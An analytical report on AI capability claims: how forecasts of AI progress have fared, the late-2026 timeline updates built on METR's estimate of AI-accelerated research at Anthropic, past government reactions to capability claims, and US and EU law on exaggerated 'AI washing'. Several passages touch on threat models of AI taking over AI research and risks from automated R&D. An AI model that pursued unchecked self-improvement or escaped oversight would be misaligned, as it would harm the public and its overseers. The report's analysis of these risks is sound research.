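Todd reviewed the forecasts before their deadline, which makes them look somewhat worse than they may turn out to be. An early review finds underestimates first, because if AI reaches 94% in September, a forecast of 32% by December is already too low, but a forecast of 99% can't be called too high until December. Todd's own revenue forecast of $225 billion by the end of 2026 could still prove too high. But the timing can't explain errors as large as the one on FrontierMath. Most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment, so they underestimated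 AI's capabilities and revenue more than its effect on the economy.

AI Forecast Ledger gives the opposite impression. Four of the five predictions it had settled by September 2026 proved too optimistic, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site deliberately tracks the "loudest" predictions, many of them from company leaders, whereas LEAP asks a whole panel the same questions. The two records are compatible, because Todd also found that company leaders had been too optimistic, though only slightly. He suggests that when a leader expected something within six months, a good estimate would have been six to 18 months.

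The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also predicted faster progress at first than occurred. Its 2025 scenario *AI 2027* described AI taking over AI research during 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI was progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace, later revised to about 75%. One error was overestimating how much AI was speeding up programmers in early 2025. The group explained that it had published the scenario before METR, an evaluation organisation, released a study of the question. In that study, experienced programmers completed tasks that were randomly assigned to be done with or without AI tools. They took 19% longer with the tools but believed they had been faster.

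By June 2026, superforecasters no longer expected slower AI progress than experts on every question. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. Even 2028 may be too late. According to Todd, AI had reached three hours in April 2026, which left about 1.4 doublings to reach eight. In METR's tests, the length of task that AI completed 50% of the time doubled roughly every 210 days over the long run and every 135 days in 2025. If the length at 80% success doubles at either rate, AI will reach eight hours between October 2026 and February 2027.

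### Do forecasts move back after a correction?

No published study appears to have tracked forecasts before an AI announcement, after it, and again after a correction. o3 would have been a good case to study, because the released model scored lower on FrontierMath than first announced.

Forecasters who publish their reasons provide indirect evidence. After OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) used METR's measurements to conclude that progress was perhaps 50% faster than in the past but had involved no very large jumps. In January 2026, Cotra expected the length of tasks that AI could complete about half the time to rise from about five hours to 24 by the end of the year. METR then estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a very wide 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In March, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities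 (again)* (2026) still concluded that her forecast had been too conservative. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* also gives METR's measurements as the main reason one of its forecasters moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

These forecasters seem to have given outside measurements more weight than launch claims. But people who publish detailed reasons are probably more careful than most, and they may not know everything that influenced them.

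Researchers could list announcements before any corrections appear, then record a prediction market's forecast on a related question the day before each announcement, a week after it, and a week after any correction. Suppose the forecast rises from 30% to 42% and then falls to 36%. The corrected result might justify 36% by itself, so the remaining 6-point rise wouldn't show that forecasters were still misled. The researchers would also need to rule out the effects of other news from the same weeks.

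Researchers could separate these explanations by randomly giving one group of forecasters only the accurate result and another group the inflated announcement followed by a correction. Both groups would end up knowing the same facts, so any difference between their forecasts would be the lasting effect of the inflation. If individual forecasts typically varied by 20 percentage points, the researchers would need about 250 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a 5-point effect.

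### The November 2026 updates

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that its forecasts had barely changed (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Less than three months later it moved them sharply earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. Before the update, even the forecaster with the shortest timelines gave only a 50% chance of one arriving before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually every task before 2028.

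Another forecasting group, Sentinel, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*.

Lifland and colleagues name METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) as their biggest single source. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert these figures into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. (For example, 80% of a doubling gives 2^0.8, or about 1.74.) Under their most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%.

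They then tried several ways of extending the recent trend.

| Method | Main input | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Their existing model, restricted to runs that match the speed-up | METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) |
| Continue the recent pace in a straight line | Recent pace of progress | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that AI has automated | A graph published by Anthropic | Late 2027 |
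| Extend staff's estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Self-reports | Mid-2028 |
| Compare the speed-up with benchmark scores | Benchmark scores, with or without self-reports | July or December 2027 |

The top forecast moves later when the model must also match a smaller speed-up in May 2026. A sixth method, a simple theoretical model, gives a date in 2027 if AI research can accelerate without more computing power.

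The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the inputs come from Anthropic. Two of the methods use Anthropic's graph or staff estimates directly. METR did its own analysis of Anthropic's data, and its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, including scores for unreleased models. An error in Anthropic's data could therefore affect several of the forecasts at once.

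METR had far more access than a reporter or an ordinary outside tester. Its staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen people and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They were open about the weaknesses of the estimate:

- The benchmark scores imply a pace 1.9 times the old one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing them give anything from 1.1 to 2.9.
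- When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.
- Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company's stated reason was that the information could help competitors.

The choice between 1.9 and 1.4 makes a large difference. If the true pace were 1.4 times the old one and AI caused 80% of the increase, the speed-up due to AI would be about 1.3, close to what some informed forecasters already expected. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Greenblatt had estimated 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

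Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, checks METR's figure against staff reports. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the report. Progress also depends on computing power for training, which AI hasn't sped up, so she estimates that doubling the overall pace requires researchers to find better methods about 2 to 3 times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If it matters as much as their labour, labour must speed up by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises her guess to about 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. The two figures are close, but Cotra's could easily be off by a factor of two, and staff reports are unreliable. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample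 size and the framing of its questions, and concluded that it provided little evidence about the overall risk.

The update therefore rests mostly on Anthropic's data, which METR analysed and partly checked. That is better evidence than a press release. METR had little reason to flatter Anthropic and had publicly criticised its reasoning before. But outsiders can't examine the redacted evidence, so they have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points. Sentinel's update is harder to assess. If its forecasters also relied on METR's report, their agreement with the other group adds little evidence.

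Mowshowitz thinks forecasters who waited for METR's confirmation before updating had discounted the companies' statements too heavily. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing a similar acceleration for some time, and Anthropic estimated the speed-up at 1.5 or more in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's report. He is probably right about the detailed estimates, which deserved some weight even though they came from an interested party, but waiting was more reasonable when the main evidence was a weak staff survey.

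Anthropic may even have understated the change in its formal statements. In its filing for a stock market listing, it warned that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, but Cotra interprets METR's report to mean that the company had already met it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

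News reports simplified METR's estimate. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was "developing its artificial intelligence systems around twice as quickly" as a year earlier. But METR's estimate covered only well-specified tasks, and METR would not have been surprised by any speedup from 1.3 to 3 times.

It may be hard to tell whether the new forecasts come true. Lifland and colleagues count AI as a superhuman researcher roughly when a company would rather have AI and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. No company is likely to face that choice, so forecasters would have to rely on a company's statement or an evaluator's judgement to decide whether AI had met the definition. A forecaster could instead ask whether an outside group will report by December 2027 that AI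 completed a specified research project without human help.

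## What have governments done in response to capability claims?

Governments have started research programmes, cut them and called urgent meetings after hearing what AI could supposedly do. A decision that follows a claim can still have other causes, such as a tight budget or a rival country's plans. Three questions help to separate them:

- Did the decision come after the claim?
- Did officials cite the claim, in documents or on the record?
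- Would the government probably have made the same decision anyway?

The table below grades the evidence that each claim influenced a government decision. The evidence is strong if the claim came first, officials cited it, and they probably would not have acted without it. It is moderate if officials cited the claim but had other substantial reasons to act. It is weak if they gave different reasons or were already likely to make the decision. The grades don't measure whether the claim was true or the decision wise.

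| Claim | Decision | Did officials cite it? | Likely anyway? | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A computer translated Russian, 1954 | US agencies fund machine translation | Yes | Partly | Moderate |
| Useful machine translation is near, 1954 onwards | US funding shrinks in the 1960s | Yes, as a disappointment | Partly | Moderate |
| Intelligent robots are near, up to 1972 | Britain cuts basic AI research after 1973 | Yes, as a disappointment | Partly | Moderate |
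| Japan will build reasoning computers, 1981 | Britain's Alvey Programme, 1983 | Yes | Not on that scale | Strong |
| Japan will build reasoning computers, 1981 | US Strategic Computing programme, 1983 | Yes, when seeking money | Quite possibly | Moderate |
| AI will soon match people, from company leaders | A sentence in a European Commission speech, 2025 | Yes | No | Strong |
| AI will soon match people, from company leaders | EU investment in AI, 2025 | Not as far as the disclosed sources show | Probably | Weak |
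| DeepSeek trained a leading model for under $6 million | US limits on Nvidia's H20 chip, 2025 | In Congress, but not in the stated reason | Probably | Weak |
| Mythos can break into every major operating system, 2026 | US Treasury meeting with bank chiefs | Yes | No | Strong |

### Machine translation: the money and the report

The Georgetown-IBM demonstration of January 1954 made front-page news, but Georgetown received no official grant until June 1956. The machine translation historian John Hutchins (2004) explains in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* that the Central Intelligence Agency provided the money through the National Science Foundation, apparently in response to Soviet interest. The House Committee on Science and Astronautics reported in *Research on Mechanical Translation* (1960) that Soviet researchers had started work after studying reports of the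 demonstration. The demonstration may therefore have won Georgetown its grant indirectly, by starting a Soviet programme that worried US officials.

The committee accurately described the demonstration as a success "on a limited basis". The agencies also had reasons to fund the work that didn't depend on the demonstration. The CIA estimated that Soviet scientists and engineers published about 780 million words a year and that Americans were translating 53 million of them, or 7%. Paul Borel (1960), who testified for the agency, dated its interest in machine translation to 1951, three years before the demonstration.

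The CIA was much too optimistic about speed. It told the committee that a human translator averaged no more than 2,600 words a day, while a computer could produce 3,000 to 50,000 an hour. It expected the computer to be much faster than a translator working alone, even if people had to correct the output. When Georgetown tried this in 1962, the corrected translation took slightly longer than an ordinary human one and cost more.

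Three US agencies asked a panel of scientists, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), to assess machine translation. Its 1966 report, *Language and Machines*, concluded that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text without human editing, and that "none is in immediate prospect". In one test it cited, people reading uncorrected machine translations of Russian physics were 21% slower than people reading human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower.

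ALPAC also printed some of the 1954 sentences after samples from four newer systems. The old sentences read better, and the panel called such early results "deceptively encouraging". Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, considers the comparison unfair because Georgetown had built its first program around those sentences, while the newer systems translated unprepared text.

The panel doubted the need for machine translation as well as its quality. One government translation service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. Even a much better program would have found little demand among the agencies paying for it.

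The agencies had spent $19.8 million by then, according to a table from the report on the National Academies website. Hutchins puts the amount that actually went to US machine translation research at $12 million to $13 million. Substantial US funding then stopped for about 20 years, though it had already begun to decline. Georgetown's money had run out in 1963, and projects at Harvard and two other universities had ended by 1964. Nelson (1967), reporting on ALPAC in *Science*, found only a few American institutions still working on the problem. However, a Texas project continued until 1975.

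The cut also went further than ALPAC wanted. Its chairman, John Pierce, recommended $2.5 million to $3 million a year for research on computers and language. He did so in a separate statement because of fears that the report, read by itself, would end support for the whole subject.

### Lighthill's report

ALPAC's findings soon became evidence against AI in Britain. The Science Research Council, which funded most British work on AI, asked the Cambridge mathematician James Lighthill to review the field, and he did so in two months in 1972. The published *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) includes replies from four other researchers.

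Lighthill sorted the research into three groups. He saw respectable progress in two of them, automating particular tasks and using computers to study the brain. He was harshest about the third, which was supposed to connect the other two. He called it "building robots", and it included programs that solved puzzles or discussed toy blocks. He wrote of "the lamentable failure of such inflated predictions" and, citing the American review, called machine translation the most notorious disappointment.

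Lighthill also made a technical argument about what he called the combinatorial explosion. A program with 10 options at every step of a problem has to consider 100,000 sequences to look five steps ahead, and 10^20 to look 20 steps ahead. A computer a thousand times faster could look only three steps further in the same time. Programs avoided the explosion when people gave them detailed knowledge of one kind of problem, which made Lighthill doubt that anyone would soon build a general problem-solver.

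*Brain boxes*, a Royal Society article (Bushell, 2025), reports that funding for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly. But the council was already worried about poor results and about the cost of the American computer that Edinburgh's researchers wanted. Edinburgh's department was also quarrelling internally, and one of its leading members, Christopher Longuet-Higgins, took Lighthill's side. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) shows that the council gave Lighthill a preliminary steer, although it presented his report as independent. Agar traces Lighthill's criticism to his lifelong belief that the best research stays close to practical problems. The council might well have cut the money even without the failed predictions.

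Lighthill was largely right about what AI could do in 1972, but his predictions were less reliable. He wrote that recognising handwriting "appears completely out of reach", but by the late 1990s American banks were using neural networks to read handwritten cheques.

### Japan's ten-year plan

In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry presented plans for a "fifth generation" of computers that would draw conclusions from stored knowledge and understand ordinary language. The announcement was a forecast rather than a milestone claim, because Japan had not built the machines. The ten-year project began in 1982.

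British officials and industrialists had attended the Tokyo conference where the ministry described its plans. The government then set up a committee under John Alvey, whose 1982 report described the Japanese project as a competitive threat. The resulting Alvey Programme was worth about £350 million over five years, and industry paid a large part of it. British researchers were already trying to revive AI. Proposals from a review meeting in September 1982 became the programme's AI section, and the following month the computer scientist Roger Needham and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer recommended strengthening AI research at Edinburgh. But after almost a decade of official doubt, it seems unlikely that they would have received nearly that much money without the Japanese project.

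The US military's research agency, DARPA, started its Strategic Computing programme in 1983 and spent about $1 billion on it over ten years. Japan's plans helped the programme's supporters win money from Congress. But DARPA had funded AI since the 1960s, and its managers already wanted to combine their separate projects on chips, computer design and AI. They might have launched a similar, perhaps smaller, programme even if Japan had never announced its own.

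Japan's project ended in 1992. Its engineers built working parallel computers, but not machines that could converse or reason as the early publicity had suggested. Britain and the United States had responded to a goal that Japan didn't reach, although their programmes trained researchers and produced some useful technology.

### Who told the Commission?

In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told a conference on the EU budget that officials now expected AI to "approach human reasoning" as soon as "next year", according to The National (2025). She said they had expected this around 2050 when the EU negotiated its current budget. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties filed a freedom of information request asking for the basis of the claim, and the Commission eventually supplied its sources.

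The statements at issue were made by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, according to an open letter reprinted on a Czech blog, *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025). Seventy-three scientists had signed the letter when the Irish council published it in November, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). They called the executives' remarks "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology". They asked Commission President von der Leyen to retract her own comment on AI and seek impartial scientific evidence, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims* adds that they worried the Commission would lose credibility as a regulator and buyer of AI.

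The disclosure is unusually direct evidence of influence, because governments seldom have to reveal where a sentence in a speech came from. The influence on spending is much less clear. *AI hype is steering EU policy off course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025) argues that the Commission's AI Continent plan contains the same kind of speculation, because it includes a prediction that the next models will bring "a leap in capabilities". The plan came out in April 2025, a month before the speech, so the speech can't have caused it. The executives' forecasts might have contributed to the plan, but the Commission disclosed sources only for von der Leyen's remark, and it also wanted Europe to catch up with the United States and China.

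The scientists were right about the sourcing, because all three executives led companies that gain when people expect rapid progress, and better evidence was available. The *International AI Safety Report*, which experts from many countries had published that January, described wide disagreement about how quickly AI would advance.

The forecast has turned out better than its sources gave reason to expect. Nobody can score it strictly, because "approach human reasoning" has no agreed test. But in 2026 AI proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so "next year" looks far closer to the truth than 2050. A government that relied on the older estimate would have been badly unprepared.

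### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million covered

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, and news spread that it had matched leading American models for less than $6 million. Nvidia's market value fell by almost $600 billion on 27 January.

The figure came from the technical report for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, on which R1 was based. DeepSeek had used 2.788 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H800 chips and assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

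2.788 million × $2 = $5.576 million

DeepSeek stated that its cost figure covered only the official training of V3, not earlier research and experiments. The figure also left out the cost of buying the chips and of turning V3 into R1. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had spent more than $500 million on hardware over its history. DeepSeek's own claim was therefore accurate, but it became inflated when people repeated the cost of one training run as the cost of developing the model. The run was still cheap. Amodei wrote that month, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, that one of Anthropic's comparable models had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

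The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, and people drew opposite conclusions from the low cost of training DeepSeek's V3. Some argued that the controls had failed, or had even pushed Chinese engineers to become more efficient. Others, including Amodei, replied that the controls mattered more because a company that did so much with limited chips would do even more with better ones. The V3 result couldn't settle this, because DeepSeek could have legally bought the Nvidia H800 chips it used before the United States tightened the rules in October 2023. Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the first controls, and companies could sell it to China until then. Its use to train V3 in 2024 therefore showed little about whether the stricter rules worked.

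In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence to sell another chip, the H20, to China. Members of Congress had urged this, citing DeepSeek. In *DeepSeek Unmasked*, published the same month, a House committee called for tighter controls. But Nvidia told investors that the government had said it was concerned the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Officials under the previous president had also discussed restricting the H20. In July the administration told Nvidia that it would grant licences. DeepSeek clearly changed the debate, but there is little sign that its cost claim decided the policy.

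### Bankers and Mythos

On 7 April 2026, the week Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of large US banks to warn them about the model. Reuters' *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks, sources say* (2026) relied on two unnamed people, but White House adviser Kevin Hassett soon confirmed the meeting on Fox News. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) quotes him as saying the officials "went through the cyber risks".

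Bessent called the bank CEOs together to make sure that the banks knew about Mythos and similar future models and were protecting their systems, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). The meeting was easy to arrange because many of the executives were already in Washington for another one. Nothing in the reports suggests that it would have happened without Anthropic's claim.

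Mythos also came up at the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank the following week. The war in the Middle East dominated the talks, but Bloomberg's *Mythos AI Sparks Fear and Confusion Among Global Finance Elite* (2026) reported that Mythos added "a layer of dread" and that there were far more questions than answers. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, warned of what could happen if the model fell into the wrong hands, according to Longport.

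Most of these officials could not try the unreleased model or see the unpatched flaws it had found. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos that month and confirmed much of the claim, but finance ministries in countries without such an institute had to either trust Anthropic or wait.

### Three ways to get it wrong

Governments can act on capability claims that later fail. The best example is machine translation, on which agencies spent more than $10 million in the decade or so after 1954 and got almost nothing they could use. The ALPAC report did credit the work with valuable advances in linguistics, so the loss was smaller than the spending suggests.

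Governments can also ignore a claim that turns out to be true. Victor Yngve, who led the translation project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told ALPAC that the systems of the day were useless without editing, but that he was "convinced that we will some day reach the point" where fully automatic translation would be feasible and economical. He was right on both points, but funders acted mainly on the first. The US Air Force began using Systran, a descendant of the Georgetown work, in 1970. It is uncertain how much the lost funding delayed progress, because the methods that eventually worked needed far more computing power and digital text than anyone had in 1966.

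The third harm is a loss of trust. Hutchins writes that after ALPAC, an interest in machine translation was "almost shameful". Lighthill then used the failed predictions of the 1950s and 1960s as a reason to doubt those of 1972. Some of that doubt was justified, since one scientist had told him that human-scale general intelligence was possible in the 1980s. But the whole field lost credibility, including people who had made no such promises.

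It is harder to find a case in which officials dismissed a true warning of danger because of earlier false alarms. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse, then released it nine months later after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Even if that episode damaged trust in such warnings, Bessent and Powell still acted on Anthropic's warning.

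How much evidence a government needs before it acts depends on the cost of acting on a false claim and the cost of ignoring a true one. If a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L if the claim is true, it is worth taking when the probability that the claim is true exceeds C/L. If checking the banks' defences costs $10 million and would prevent $500 million in damage, the checks are worth it at any probability above 2%, so an unproven company claim may be enough. A $400 million research programme that would return $500 million if the claim is true needs a probability above 80%, and a press release should not be enough. Cheap, reversible steps also give officials time to test the claim before they commit to expensive ones.

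### Is danger good advertising?

Companies can gain by describing their own products as dangerous. A customer who hears that a model can break into any operating system will conclude that it is very good with software, and an investor may too. Warnings can also lead to rules that hurt competitors. Compliance costs of $50 million a year would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, but all the revenue of one that takes in $50 million.

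Amodei's plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, has met with this suspicion. He proposed a law requiring the leading developers to assess risks, accept outside testing and allow evaluators inside their laboratories. Under the plan, governments could block risky training, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has bent regulation to serve itself instead of the public.

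One reply is that several of the warnings have proved correct, as the flaws Mythos found in Firefox and the attack on Hugging Face showed. A company can profit from a true warning, so its motive is a reason to check the claim rather than reject it.

The other reply is that companies have asked for limits on themselves. Anthropic gave up sales by keeping Mythos Preview from general release, and Amodei's plan would let a government stop training at his own company. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies had already signed a letter in July asking the US government to support work on ways to slow automated AI development. Most of these employees would gain little from a rule that raised a rival's costs, though many probably own shares in their employers.

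These replies answer the charge of empty marketing better than the charge of regulatory capture, because a company can sincerely propose a rule that also favours it. Withholding a model costs a company money immediately, but calling for a law costs it little until the law passes, and it can support strict rules in public while lobbying over the details.

If the waiting period applied only to the developer with the strongest model, that developer would bear most of the burden, and rivals could use the 60 to 90 days to catch up. The leader would keep its head start if every developer had to wait on reaching the same level of capability. Sacks's charge would be more convincing if the final rules burdened smaller developers whose models posed little risk, and less convincing if they mainly affected Anthropic and its largest rivals.

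## What rules and checks apply to capability claims?

Existing laws punish some false claims about AI. Most of these laws protect people who spend money because of a claim, such as investors and customers. Officials and forecasters who rely on the same claim usually have no such protection.

### Who can act, and what they must prove

| Law | Who can act | What they must show | Must they prove intent? |
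|---|---|---|---|
| US securities fraud (Rule 10b-5) | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), prosecutors, investors | A materially false or misleading statement connected with buying or selling securities; investors must also show that they relied on it and lost money because of it | Yes, or recklessness |
| US securities sales (Section 17(a)(2)) | The SEC | The seller obtained money through such a statement | No, carelessness is enough |
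| US consumer law (Section 5 of the FTC Act) | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | A claim likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choice | No |
| State consumer laws | State attorneys general, and often customers | Usually much the same | Usually not |
| California's SB 53 | The state's attorney general | A materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | No, but reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt |
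| The EU's AI Act | The European Commission | Misleading information in reply to a formal request | No, carelessness is enough |

A statement is material if it would matter to a reasonable investor or customer. Regulators can often win without showing why a company exaggerated, which helps because the motive is often unclear.

### What companies tell investors

The SEC brought its first cases over exaggerated claims about AI in March 2024, against two investment advisers. Delphia had advertised AI that used its clients' data to predict which companies were "about to make it big", but the SEC (2024) found that it had no such AI. Global Predictions had falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings.

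The January 2025 case against Presto Automation concerned its claims to investors about a voice system for drive-through restaurants. Presto said the system eliminated human order taking and completed more than 95% of orders without intervention. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), the figure meant only that nobody in the restaurant had stepped in. In the first version of Presto's own system, software turned the customer's speech into text, and workers in places such as the Philippines and India entered every order. A later version still needed them for about 70% of orders. One executive had warned colleagues that investors did not know the AI was "doing NONE of the work".

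Presto's claim would score 3 for autonomy and the evidence 0 or 1, so the gap is at least 2. The SEC charged the company under Section 17(a)(2), which does not require intent. *SEC Enforcement Announces First "AI Washing" Case Against a Public Company* (2025) describes this as very probably the first case against a listed company for "AI washing", a term modelled on "greenwashing" that means exaggerating one's use of AI. Perera (2025) reported in *SEC Says Restaurant Tech Co. Misled Investors On AI Product* that Presto had raised about $65 million in two share offerings while making misleading statements, but that the settlement did not require it to pay any money.

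Individuals can face criminal charges and prison. The former head of Kubient, an advertising company that claimed its AI had caught fraud in data it had never analysed, pleaded guilty and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison. In *The First Real Test* (2026), a review of these cases, the law firm Quinn Emanuel expects the prosecution of Albert Saniger to be the first to reach trial. Saniger, who founded the shopping app Nate, raised more than $40 million. Prosecutors allege that he claimed a success rate of 93% to 97% for its AI when the true automation rate was "effectively zero" and call-centre workers placed the orders. He has pleaded not guilty. Because the earlier companies settled, no trial has yet tested how far the law on AI washing extends.

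Investors also sue companies over AI claims. *Inflated AI claims are under fire* (Weiner, 2026) counts 51 AI-related securities class actions in five years, most of them alleging overstated capabilities. Weiner is a securities litigator, and the count covers accusations rather than proven exaggerations. Investors may sue after a company's share price falls, which can happen even if its claim was sound.

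By late 2026 the SEC was still bringing cases. In August it settled with GenesisAI, a start-up, over what *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (SEC, 2026) calls misrepresentations of projected revenue, valuation and customer demand. *AI startup misled investors* (Investment Executive) reports that the complaint alleged only negligence. The founder agreed to pay about $109,000, or 2% of the $5.3 million the company had raised.

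In October, the SEC's enforcement director, David Woodcock, said the agency was examining AI companies' disclosures and that "enforcement will be present" where investors don't get accurate information (Prentice, *US SEC’s top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*, 2026). The SEC has no special rule to apply, because earlier staff guidance and an advisory committee's proposal were not binding (EconoTimes, *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action*, 2026). It is also bringing fewer cases overall. It filed 348 in the year to September 2026, which WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) describes as a continued decline.

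### What companies tell customers

In September 2024, the FTC, which protects US consumers, announced actions against five companies under the name Operation AI Comply (VentureBeat, *FTC crackdown on DoNotPay and others is warning for all AI-powered companies*). One of them, DoNotPay, had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay had to pay $193,000 and may not repeat the comparison without sufficient evidence.

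In a later case, Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. Independent testing found 53% accuracy on general text, according to Law360's *FTC Requires Co. To Cease Inaccurate AI Detection Claims* (2025). An FTC official called that "no better than a coin toss", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims*. The FTC alleged that Workado had tuned the underlying model to classify only academic writing, so the advertisement overstated the tool's scope as well as its accuracy.

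The final order requires Workado to have competent and reliable evidence for any accuracy claim "at the time it is made". This requirement is very close to the test for an inflated claim.

The FTC has since narrowed its approach. DiResta (2026), in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, explains that a White House plan called for the agency to review actions that might burden AI innovation. In December 2025 the FTC cancelled an order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews, reasoning that a product isn't illegal merely because somebody might misuse it. But the agency still brings cases over false descriptions of what products do. One group of companies had advertised a service that supposedly targeted advertisements using conversations picked up through people's devices. The FTC alleged that the service used no voice data and consisted of resold email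 lists.

A policy statement that the FTC proposed in July 2026 could matter more to large developers. According to DiResta, the FTC believes that a company may deceive customers if it misrepresents how often its system is wrong, and that a fine-print disclosure won't correct a false impression about what the system is designed to do. If the agency applied the fine-print principle to benchmark tables, OpenAI's footnote about Astra's harness might not be enough.

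Penalties are often small because the companies have little money left. Air AI, which sold business opportunities based on conversational AI, agreed to an $18 million judgment. The FTC expected to collect $50,000 of it, about 0.3%.

States can bring their own cases. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarised patients' records for hospitals. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, meaning that the software almost never made serious things up. The attorney general alleged that the company's figures were probably inaccurate, which it denied. Pieces paid no fine, but agreed either to explain how it defined and calculated such figures or to hire an independent auditor.

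A claim like that needs a lot of evidence. If reviewers find no errors in n summaries, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). Pieces would therefore have needed about 300,000 checked summaries with no severe errors to support its claim.

### Claims that no agency polices

These laws also cover executives' posts and demonstration videos. In 2021 the SEC accused the founder of the truck maker Nikola of misleading investors through tweets, interviews and a video of a prototype that seemed to be driving but was rolling downhill. The laws apply to private companies too. *AI Washing Enforcement Continues, Highlighting Risks to Companies and Investors* describes fraud charges against the founder of Joonko, a recruitment start-up.

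To win a case over Weil's post about ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems, the SEC would have to connect the post to a sale of securities and show that a reasonable investor would have cared about the problems. The FTC would have to show that the post was likely to affect customers' choices, and very few people subscribe to ChatGPT to solve old problems in number theory. Yet the post could easily have led a forecaster to raise their estimate of AI's mathematical ability.

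Vague claims are even safer legally, because American courts generally treat loose boasts, known as puffery, as too imprecise to mislead a reasonable person. A company that advertises 98% accuracy can face FTC action, while a slogan like "Welcome to the AGI era" carries little legal risk. Quinn Emanuel advises companies to take particular care with "concrete, verifiable metrics". This is good advice, but some companies may respond by publishing fewer numbers.

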